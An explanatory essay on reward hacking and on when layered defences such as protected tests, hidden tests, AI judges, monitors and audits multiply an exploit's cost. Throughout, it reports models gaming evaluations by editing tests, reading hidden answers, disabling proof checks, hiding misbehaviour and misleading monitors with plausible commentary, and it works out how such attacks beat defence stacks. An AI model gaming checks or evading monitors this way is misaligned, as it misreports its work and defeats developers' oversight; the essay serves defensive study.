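# How layered independent defences raise the cost of specification gaming, and when they fail to

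## What is specification gaming, and what does it cost an attacker?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what the people who stated it intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying a classmate's homework, without learning the material. It arises in artificial intelligence because developers train and test systems against scores that only stand in for what they want.

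Developers who worry about specification gaming usually stack several defences. They expect an exploit (a behaviour that earns the score without the intended result) to be far harder to find if it has to get past all of them. Sometimes it is, but in other stacks the extra defences add little or nothing. The difference depends on how hard an exploit is to find and on how the defences fail.

The classic example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal, as most people understand it, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. An agent that OpenAI trained on those points found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent scored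 on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a faulty specification, since the learning algorithm worked as it should. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed, so a small mistake in the objective matters more as algorithms improve.

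METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The cheating made METR's estimate of the model's time horizon nearly useless. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

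### A formal definition

Most of these systems learn through reinforcement learning. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible output. The true reward is what the developers would give if they could see and judge everything that matters to them. Because they cannot, they train the system on a proxy reward, which is a measurable substitute.

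An evaluator is whatever computes the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds now in use. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade answers. A verifier is a program, such as a set of software tests or a checker for mathematical answers. Each compresses a complicated judgement into a simple score, so it gives the same score to outputs that differ in ways people care about. A flawed evaluator might rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it.

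*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

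Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a choice of rooms that scores higher on this proxy never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores one and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores zero, even though the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

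Unhackable proxies are very rare. If the system can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random in any proportion, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and two different sets of weights will rank some policies differently once every mixture is available. A second theorem shows that useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with the corrected condition that the action frequencies of the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

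The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. It counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever produce, and it also counts harmless disagreements, where a policy with a low proxy score has a high true reward. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to any hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is easier to apply to a real system, but it would not count a coding model that cheats on a tenth of its tasks, as long as the model does better overall than before training. The looser everyday definition is more useful for studying defences, because a defence has to deal with individual exploits.

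If almost any proxy has exploits, as the theorem suggests, defenders cannot realistically expect to remove them all. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing specification gaming requires restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. Most practical defences do a little of both, which makes exploits harder to reach.

### Who the attacker is

The term "attacker" comes from computer security, and here it means anything that searches for a high score by unintended means. During training, the attacker is the optimisation process. The model produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This process works the same way however an output got its score, so if one attempt in ten thousand finds a loophole, the update reinforces it along with the other high-scoring outputs.

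At run time, the attacker is an agent working on a task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave several current coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment with no network access and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models did so on the harder problems. Some of what Gui counts as looking for the fix is debatable, since an engineer might list the installed packages for innocent reasons. Gui argues that the habit is a shortcut learned in training environments where the answer did leak, which would make the run-time attacker a product of the training-time one. This is plausible, but records of what finished models do cannot show how they came to do it.

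Neither attacker needs to intend harm. The boat had no intentions about racing at all. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, which is harder to describe as an accident, but a defence has to withstand the same search whether or not anything like a motive is behind it.

Both attackers need an opening. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an automatic check flagged most runs for hacking on a test of how well models call software functions, and auditors agreed with most of the flags. On a set of competition mathematics problems, no agent hacked in any run. When there was an opening, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly hacked by writing training examples to cover the test items they had just failed. The GPT models rarely hacked, and when they did, they mostly reran the same recipe with new random seeds and kept the best result.

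### What an exploit costs

Attacker cost is the effort it takes to find an exploit and use it. These two steps can differ greatly in difficulty. In training, finding an exploit is usually harder than using it, because once an exploit has earned reward, the updates make it more common and each further use takes little effort.

The simplest way to measure an attacker's effort is to count attempts. Rerunning a recipe under new seeds until one run scores well requires almost nothing except more attempts. But a one-line answer takes a moment to generate, while a full run through a large code repository can take a great deal of computation, so the same number of attempts may be trivial in one setting and infeasible in another.

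Training against a reward model adds another kind of cost, departure from the starting model. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which in words is

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible outputs, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A change that exploits the evaluator produces a net gain only if the reward it adds exceeds β times the divergence it adds. The penalty is large for a bizarre output that the starting model would almost never produce, but small for padding an answer with a few more confident paragraphs, which is partly why long-windedness is such a common exploit.

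A shortcut can also lose the agent reward, because it takes time away from the task. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed the training runs of one of its coding models in an environment it had already hardened against leaks. The model passed the tests in 60 percent of runs overall, but in only 47 percent of runs where it tampered with the tests and 41 percent where it tampered with the software that runs them. It passed in 72 percent of runs where it retrieved an existing solution. These are only weak associations. If agents turn to tampering when they are stuck, as Gui's records suggest, then the tampering runs include more of the hard tasks and would have failed more often anyway. The figures are consistent with some shortcuts reducing reward, but they do not show by how much.

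Skill is the hardest cost to measure. The agents in Gui's study first searched the named branches of the project's version history. When they found nothing there, they searched the raw storage for deleted commits, which takes specialised knowledge, and then the whole disk. Each time a route was closed, the next required more expertise. Such a requirement stops weak models but barely hinders strong ones, and it becomes easier to meet with every new generation of models.

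These units do not convert into one another, and an exploit's cost can be low in one but high in another. Computer security has had a similar difficulty for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the cost of getting round a protection, its "work factor", with the resources of the likely attacker. Sometimes this comparison is easy. There are 456,976 four-letter passwords, which would take a person a long time to type but would take a machine trying a million a second less than half a second.

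But according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder took their principle from physical security and thought it applied only "imperfectly" to computers. Many protections can't be defeated by systematic trial. An attacker gets past them by finding a mistake in how they were built, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Reward exploits very often depend on such mistakes. A developer can count the attempts that have failed so far, but that count is weaker evidence than it looks if the next model has learned something the last one had not.

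### Several defences at once

Security engineers respond to this uncertainty with defence in depth. They place several protections in the attacker's way, so that the failure of one does not let the attack through. The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in industry and aviation, compared each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes in all the slices line up. In specification gaming, the hope is that an exploit must beat every layer at once, and that few exploits can. How much harder this makes an attack can be calculated, but the calculation assumes that the holes in each layer are independent of those in the others, which may not be true even of defences built separately.

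A small example makes the layers concrete. A developer asks a coding agent to write a function that converts dates from one format to another, and rewards the agent when the tests pass. Three layers stand in the way of an undeserved reward:

- Protected test files: the agent can read the visible tests but has no permission to change them.
- Hidden tests: the function must also pass tests that the agent cannot read.
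- An AI judge: a language model reads the code and rejects anything that looks written for the tests instead of the task.

Without any of these defences, the easiest exploit is to edit the test file so that every test passes. If the developer protects the files, the agent can instead copy the dates and expected answers from the visible tests into a lookup table in the function, which then works only for those dates. The table fails the hidden tests, but an agent that finds out what they contain can extend it, and agents in METR's evaluation did look for such information. The judge can still see a long list of dates in the function, so the agent also has to disguise the list as ordinary date arithmetic, and at some point writing a correct function becomes less work.

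The layers in such a stack rely on different evidence. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which an AI judge and a mechanical check for edits to the test files could disagree for this reason. The mechanical check was also useful because the judge was less capable than the models it graded, and the check did not depend on the judge's ability.

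None of the three layers makes it harder for the agent to copy a finished version of the function, if one exists somewhere on the machine. The agent doesn't have to touch the test files, and because the copied code is good, it passes the hidden tests and reads well. A customer who only wants dates converted may not mind, but a developer who is training a model to program has rewarded it for searching the disk.

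## Which defences can be stacked, and what does each make harder?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggested giving a system several rewards, since a combination might be harder to hack than any single reward. The rewards could be different measures of the same informal goal, or the same formula computed by physically separate means. A developer could combine them by taking the average, the minimum or a quantile.

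If the rewards are averaged, a very high score on one can make up for low scores on the others, so an attacker may need to fool only one, whereas taking the minimum forces an exploit to do well on all of them. But the paper also warns that some bad behaviour may affect every reward together. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. A second reward computed from the same cameras would rise too. A reward for the amount of rubbish collected would not, although the robot could earn that one by making messes to clean up. To beat both, it would have to close its eyes and also tip out rubbish to collect, which is more work but still possible.

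Using several evaluators makes it harder for an agent to find an output that all of them overrate, but it doesn't help when an exploit bypasses their judgement. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they target: surface features such as length, the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator itself, or the surrounding environment of tools, logs and tests. If an agent alters the log that a panel of AI judges reads, all of the judges will be wrong, even though they may disagree about a padded answer.

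### Closing loopholes in the environment

Developers can restrict what the agent may read and change, and can score its work outside the sandbox (its sealed-off workspace) with a clean copy of the scoring code. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what each of these defences does alone. They gave two small language models three machine-learning tasks in a workspace that held both the scoring code and the test data. They also ran a scripted attack that rewrote the scoring code and read the test data during training.

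With no defences, the attack succeeded both by changing the scoring and by reading the test data in all 120 episodes for each model. Scoring with a clean outside copy defeated the first route, but the attack still reached the test data every time. Blocking the test data closed the second route but not the first. The attack's success fell to zero only with both defences in place, because an attacker needs just one open route and blocking one does not make the other harder. Unscripted agents tried to change the scoring in half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data, so the outside copy was enough for them. Using that copy lengthened the median running time by 25 to 31 percent.

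*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested four such defences on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models worked through multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or searching logs, and a set of rules checked each run's record for exploits.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or markers for each task | 5.2% | 20% |
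| Recomputing intermediate steps | 4.4% | 32% |
| Removing grading files from the agent's reach | 4.1% | 37% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, with strict formats | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

The models completed about as many tasks with all four defences as with none. If each defence stopped the same share of exploits whether or not the others were in place, about a fifth of the exploits would remain, in 1.3 percent of runs. The measured rate is slightly lower. But Thaman gives no error margins for the single defences, and the rates depend on how often the models try an exploit as well as how often they succeed, so the table is only weak evidence that the four defences stop different exploits.

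Isolated scoring also has limits, and *BenchShield* (2026) describes two cases that got past it. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent's file switched off the check that makes such a proof trustworthy, so the verifier gave full marks to an invalid proof even though it rebuilt the project from scratch as designed. In the other, an agent had to work out which telecoms records belonged together. It found the public repository that the task came from, downloaded the hidden answers and put them into the required format. Comparing its output with the correct answers could not expose this, because the output was correct and contained no trace of how the agent had obtained it.

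### Hidden and varied tests

Hidden tests make it harder to discover what the evaluator will accept. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. The researchers changed tests from two established benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for instance by adding a test that required a different answer to a question already asked. They told the models to prioritise the instructions, so any pass meant a model had cheated. GPT-5, the best performer among the 2025 models they tested, cheated on 54 percent of the larger software tasks with contradictory tests.

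When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. The models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because honest programmers learn from tests too. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 had other ways to cheat. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks on it both passed.

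Varying the tests makes an exploit harder to reuse. If the dates in the date-conversion example change on every run, a lookup table copied from the last run no longer works. Varying the tests doesn't stop an agent that can find the current answers, though. Random names and markers had the smallest effect of the four defences in Thaman's table.

A failed hidden test is also poor evidence of gaming, because honest mistakes cause failures too. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, cites SpecBench, a benchmark that counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. Its creators report that most of the gap comes from features that fail to work together, and that deliberate exploits are rare. Developers can still use hidden tests to withhold the reward in such cases, but they will misjudge how often the model is gaming if they treat every failure as gaming.

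### Monitors

A monitor checks the record of an agent's actions, or the reasoning it wrote, for signs of gaming. To get past it, the agent has to disguise the exploit as well as find it, and how much disguise it needs depends on what the monitor checks.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to look for ways round the automatic checks on 1,860 command-line tasks, and confirmed that 331 were hackable. They then had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate runs looked. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of legitimate runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the hacks when it had the full record. That fell to 62 percent when the researchers rewrote the agents' commentary to remove any mention of hacking, and to 44 percent when they deleted the commentary altogether.

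These rates look worse when most runs are honest. At the 6.5 percent exploit rate in Thaman's undefended environment, 1,000 runs would include 65 exploits. A monitor with access only to the actions would catch about 29 of them and raise about 47 false alarms. Bercovich and colleagues also instructed their models to hack, and a model with permission to hack may discuss it more openly than one without. The monitor, GPT-5.4, had produced some of the hacks itself, and it was better at spotting its own than those of the other two models. This may be because its hacks were more blatant, but a comparison with only one monitor can't settle that.

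An agent's commentary on its work can mislead a monitor as well as inform it. Monitors built on two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the simpler tasks in ImpossibleBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger ones. In one run that the monitor missed, the task was to stop a database program from using outdated settings, but the altered test required them. The agent complied with the test and said it was preserving "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. A monitor may also have no explanation to read, since Thaman found no stated rationale in 28 percent of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible.

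Kezendirane compared a small monitor with a more capable one on a task where an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent can inflate its score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete. A small agent's 60 runs included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. The small monitor, built on Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 exploits and flagged none of the honest failures. Under a different prompt, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 honest failures. The more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 exploits and flagged one honest failure.

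The study's main measure was the chance that an attempted exploit would get a higher suspicion score than an honest failure with an equally misleading result. This was 0.64 for Llama and 0.80 for Gemini; guessing would give 0.5. Because there were only 14 exploits, the 95 percent intervals are wide (0.53 to 0.77 for Llama, 0.66 to 0.93 for Gemini) and overlap. The result favours Gemini, the more capable monitor, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

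A simple program with two rules did better than either model, catching all 14 exploits with one false alarm. But the rules covered only the two exploits that Kezendirane already knew about. Neither the rules nor Gemini caught any of 25 scripted runs of a third exploit, in which the agent padded the list with extra orders to raise the completed fraction. Gemini usually described the padding accurately but did not class it as manipulation. Llama flagged all 25 runs but wrongly explained that the agent had removed orders. Stacking the rules with Gemini, the better monitor, would therefore have added nothing against this exploit, even though one is a short program and the other a language model.

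Monitors also need evidence in a form they can use. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger, who found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested "trip wires", deliberate vulnerabilities that an honest agent would leave alone and that raise an alarm when used. Such alarms need little interpretation, but a capable agent might recognise the trap and use a different exploit.

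### Limits on optimisation and human audits

A limit on optimisation, such as the penalty on divergence from the starting model, doesn't try to recognise an exploit at all. If the starting model would produce an exploit with probability p, the cheapest way for a trained model to produce it every time costs

β × ln(1/p).

For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned models generalise, used a weight β of 0.05 in one of its comparison methods. At that weight the penalty, β ln(1/p), would be 0.69, so if passing the tests gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0, the exploit still scores higher than failing. Making it a thousand times rarer would add only another 0.35 to the penalty. Rarity helps far more by delaying discovery, because training would need about a million attempts to find the exploit.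 The penalty also falls on honest skills that the starting model lacked, since it depends only on how unfamiliar a behaviour is.

Reward capping, another proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, removes the extra reward from rare exploits with enormous scores. It doesn't stop the robot that closes its eyes, because that robot gets no more reward than it would for a clean room. Developers can also limit the number of attempts. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the larger tasks from 33 to 38 percent, while honest success rose from 80 to 83 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

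Human audits check most directly for what the developer wants, but they are the slowest layer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical user who spends a few hours looking at the result in detail, which is impractical for every training example. Auditors therefore read a sample, which makes an exploit harder to repeat undetected but rarely catches its first use. If an auditor reads a random 1 percent of runs and recognises the exploit on sight, an exploit used once has a 1 percent chance of discovery. The chance rises to 63 percent after 100 uses and 95 percent after 300, by which time training may have reinforced the exploit many times.

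Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged and 50 that they had not, and agreed with 47 of the flags. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With a sample of only 50, however, the true exploit rate among unflagged runs could still be almost 6 percent, nearly as high as the rate the rules detected in the undefended environment.

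### Lowering the model's inclination to game

Some methods reduce how often the model tries to cheat without making cheating any harder. The simplest is a better instruction. On the contest-style problems in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92 percent under a loose prompt and 1 percent under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the larger tasks, letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

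Inoculation prompting builds a similar change into training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding the result. They added a request for such code to each training prompt, for example by asking for code that works only on the given test. When they later removed the request, the model hard-coded less than a model trained on the same answers without the request. They hypothesise that the model learns to cheat when asked rather than by default. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a related method from 2025, recontextualisation, which generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then trains the model on those answers under prompts that permit it.

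Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked nearly every time when the added instruction was present, and almost never after it was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found a much weaker effect on coding tasks, where models trained with inoculation still hacked 23 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. The study's own method, an extra penalty during training, nearly eliminated hacking. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also describes the protection as partial, though Anthropic has reported using the technique for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

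Inclination and difficulty enter the sums as separate factors. The chance that a task ends in a successful exploit is

q × s,

where q is the chance that the model attempts one and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model that tries on 10 percent of tasks against defences that stop 99 percent of attempts succeeds once in a thousand tasks. So does a model that tries once in a thousand tasks with no defences at all. But if a new prompt or further training makes both models try every time, the first will succeed on 1 percent of tasks and the second on all of them.

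A model can become more inclined to exploit a task when the task gets harder, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Thaman compared standard tasks with harder versions in which the available exploits were the same but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, too small a change to be reliable alone, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when honest solutions take more work.

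### What the layers have in common

In the date-conversion example, the developer protects the test files, runs hidden tests and has an AI judge read the code. Suppose the developer also adds a monitor and personally audits some runs. To save effort, the developer writes both sets of tests and uses the agent's underlying model as judge and monitor. The layers then overlap as follows.

| Layer | Input | Model or author | Overlap |
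|---|---|---|---|
| Protected test files | Attempts to change files | Developer sets the permissions | Same machine as the hidden tests, if they are stored there |
| Hidden tests | The function's output | Developer writes the tests | Same author as the visible tests and the judge's instructions |
| AI judge | The code and its comments | Agent's underlying model | Same model as the monitor, and some of the same text |
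| Monitor | Actions, code and commentary | Agent's underlying model | Same model as the judge, and some of the same text |
| Human audit | A sample of complete runs | Developer | Same author as the tests |

An agent that gains administrator rights on the machine could both edit the protected files and read the hidden tests. A plausible code comment claiming that the list of dates supports an old format might get past both the judge and the monitor, but it would not affect the hidden tests, which run the function without reading the comment.

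The defences also share an author, which is easier to overlook. If the customer writes dates with the month first but the developer assumes the day comes first, both sets of tests will reward the wrong conversion. An agent that notices the discrepancy gets more reward by matching the tests than by following the customer's instructions. If the developer has explained the format to the judge in the same way, the judge will approve the code too, and the developer may find nothing wrong when auditing it.

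## When do the costs of several layers multiply, add up or stay the same?

Suppose that each of the three layers in the date-conversion example lets through one attempted exploit in ten. Against a single layer, the agent would need 10 attempts on average to get an exploit accepted. Against all three, the average could be 1,000, 30 or still 10, depending on whether the layers let through the same attempts and how much the agent learns from each failed attempt.

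### Three costs for one stack

Developers hope for the largest figure. It requires the layers to be independent, so that an attempt that has got past one layer still has only the usual chance at the next. It also requires overall feedback, which means that the agent learns only whether the whole stack accepted its work. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds, and the expected number of attempts is

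1 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 1,000.

The number of attempts needed varies a lot around this average. About one agent in ten would succeed within its first 100 attempts, and more than a third would still not have succeeded after 1,000.

The agent needs far fewer attempts if the exploit has separable parts and feedback shows which layer stopped it. One part might make the visible tests pass without changing them, another might supply the answers to the hidden tests, and a third might disguise the code from the judge. The agent can keep each part that works and go on to the next. Each part takes about 10 attempts, so the attempts add up to about 30. If every submission returns the verdicts of all three layers, the agent can work on all the parts at once and finish in about 18. But feedback helps much less if the parts interfere with one another. For example, if every new disguise breaks the part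 that passes the hidden tests, the agent has to start again even though the feedback shows that the judge rejected its code.

The cost stays at 10 if whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others. For example, administrator rights might let an agent rewrite the judge's instructions as well as defeat both sets of tests. Once the agent has those rights, the other two layers add nothing to the cost.

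Many real stacks probably fall between these cases. If one attempt in ten gets past the first layer, and half of the attempts that get past each layer also get past the next, the chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 40. The first success then takes 40 attempts on average, much closer to 10 than to 1,000. A rare shared weakness also limits how high this average can go. If one attempt in 200 exploits something that defeats every layer, the average cannot exceed 200 attempts, however many layers the developer adds.

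### What multiplication requires

The layers have to be independent on the attempts the attacker makes. Hidden tests and a judge that rarely accept the same honest mistakes may still accept the same exploits. Training also reinforces outputs that pass every layer, so later attempts will tend to resemble them.

The agent must also get no partial feedback, which can leak through error messages, separate scores or the reward itself. If the developer gives a third of a point for each layer passed, the reward rises whenever the agent defeats another layer, and training can improve the exploit one part at a time. Rewarding only work that every layer accepts hides this progress, although it also gives the agent less to learn from when an honest attempt nearly succeeds. If the judge runs on the agent's underlying model, the agent can produce its own feedback by checking whether its disguise looks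 suspicious before it submits the work. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered filter against misuse and found that conventional attacks never succeeded, while one designed for layered defences succeeded 71 percent of the time when the attackers could see which layer had blocked them.

The difficulties of beating each layer don't multiply if the agent can bypass all the layers at once. For example, if it finds a finished copy of the function on the machine in one run out of 20, it needs only 20 runs on average, even if the three layers would stop every other exploit. Adding a layer, such as hidden tests, can sometimes create a bypass, because the tests add a file of correct answers that the agent could steal.

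### Reusing an exploit

The agent needs the 1,000 attempts only to find an exploit. If it then uses the exploit 10,000 times, the search averages a tenth of an attempt per use. Training spreads the search over many uses in this way automatically. If a training run generates a million answers and 1 percent of them attempt an exploit, then at one success in a thousand, about ten attempts will get through. The chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. A stack of this strength would delay gaming through a reusable exploit in a long training run but probably wouldn't prevent it.

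If the holes in the layers stay the same, the agent can reuse an exploit with almost no further effort. If the hidden tests change at random from run to run, the agent has to beat them again each time. It can still keep the parts of the exploit that beat the other two layers, so each further use takes about 10 attempts. It would need another 1,000 attempts only if all three layers changed in ways that made the old exploit useless.

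Persistence can be enough to beat random checks. A judge whose verdicts vary may accept code on the tenth submission after rejecting it nine times, whereas a fixed check would reject the same code every time. A developer who relies on random checks therefore also needs to limit resubmissions.

An average pass probability can also hide a hole that is always open on some machines. Suppose one machine in ten is misconfigured so that an exploit gets past every layer, while on the rest every layer blocks it. Averaged over all the machines, each layer lets through 10 percent of attempts, but so does the whole stack. Repeating the attempt on the same machine doesn't change the result.

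### Stronger attackers

Multiplied costs fall quickly as attackers improve. The table gives the expected number of attempts against three layers.

| Pass probability at each layer | Costs multiply | Costs add | One exploit beats all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Raising each layer's pass probability from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the expected number of attempts needed to beat a single layer by a factor of three, but for three independent layers it cuts the number by a factor of 27, from 1,000 to about 37. The three layers are still worth having, since they take 11 times as many attempts to beat as one layer, but at 0.1 they took 100 times as many. A developer would need six layers at 0.3 to bring the expected number of attempts back above 1,000.

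The same arithmetic helps the developer when the layers improve. Halving the pass probability of all three layers means a model needs eight times as many attempts, on average, to beat the stack. But a new model may get better at passing all the layers at once, because better programming helps it both find the hidden tests and disguise its code, while the developer usually has to improve each layer separately.

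### When gaming pays

An attacker that can choose between gaming and honest work has to do more than find an exploit. Gaming pays when

s × R − (1 − s) × F − C > H.

Here s is the chance that the exploit gets past the whole stack, R is the reward for passing, F is the penalty for a failed exploit, C is the search cost per use of the exploit, and H is the attacker's expected payoff from honest work, minus the effort.

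If honest work on a hard task earns the reward 5 percent of the time, and we ignore penalties and the effort of searching for an exploit, gaming is the better choice against one layer with a pass probability of 0.3. Three independent layers of that strength reduce gaming's chance of success to 2.7 percent, which makes honest work the better choice. If the attacker improves until each pass probability is 0.5, that chance rises to 12.5 percent and gaming is better again. On an easy task where honest work nearly always succeeds, even one weak layer is enough to make honest work preferable. This may be one reason the models in Thaman's tests cheated more on the harder versions of the tasks.

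A penalty changes the comparison considerably. If the agent loses as much from each failed exploit as it would gain from a success, gaming is worthwhile on the hard task only when the exploit passes more than 52.5 percent of the time. But the developer can impose this penalty only after recognising that the agent was gaming, and a failed hidden test doesn't establish that.

Extra layers can also make gaming more attractive by rejecting honest work. Suppose an agent writes a correct function for 12 percent of some very hard tasks, and each layer independently rejects a tenth of correct functions. The agent also has an exploit that passes the first layer 10 percent of the time and, when it does, passes every other layer too. With one layer, the agent gets the reward 10.8 percent of the time by working honestly and 10 percent of the time by gaming. A second layer lowers the honest rate to 9.7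 percent but leaves the exploit's rate at 10 percent, so gaming becomes the better choice.

The condition describes an attacker that weighs its options, as a capable agent at work might. Ordinary training doesn't plan a search, so a high search cost makes the model less likely to come across the exploit before training ends, rather than deterring it from looking. Whether penalties deter gaming in practice depends on how the model responds to them in training.

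### Proofs that difficulty multiplies

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem for decades, because they often try to build strong protection out of weaker parts. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner (2005), in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*, proved that difficulty multiplies for a broad class of puzzles, those where whoever set the puzzle can check an answer quickly but the solver may not be able to. One example is a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that a website asks visitors to read. The site knows the text because it generated the image, but a program that can't read the image can't check its guess.

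Suppose no efficient program can solve one such puzzle with a probability above ε. Then, by the theorem, no efficient program can solve all n of a set of fresh, independent puzzles with a probability noticeably above εⁿ. With ε = 0.1 and three puzzles, the limit is one in a thousand. This holds even if the program looks at all the puzzles before answering any.

The proof shows that a program that beat this limit could also be used to beat the limit for a single puzzle. If a program solved three puzzles together more than one time in a thousand, a solver with one real puzzle could add two homemade ones, whose answers it can check, and run the program with new homemade puzzles until it got both right. The program's answer to the real puzzle would then be right more than one time in ten, which contradicts the starting assumption. This argument might not work if the program succeeds because a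 few special puzzles make the others easier when they come first. In that case the solver can keep one of those puzzles in first place and apply the same argument to the other two.

Specification gaming rarely meets the conditions of this theorem. The theorem requires a separate answer to each puzzle, but in the date-conversion example a single function has to get past every layer. The puzzles must also be new each time, while a judge's instructions and many hidden tests stay the same. The limit ε applies to every efficient program, including those that nobody has written yet, but a developer who measures a pass probability of 0.1 has measured it only for the attackers tested. Perhaps the closest match is a reward given only if the agent's answers to several newly generated tasks all pass. Even then, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that rewrites the scoring code.

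The theorem also doesn't cover a weakness that all the puzzles share by chance. Canetti and colleagues point this out for proof systems in which every copy relies on the same random string. An attacker might win every copy for a few unlucky strings and lose every copy for the rest, much like the agent on a badly configured machine. Their result applies only if the limit on the attacker's chance of winning a single copy holds for a fixed string, not just on average over all strings.

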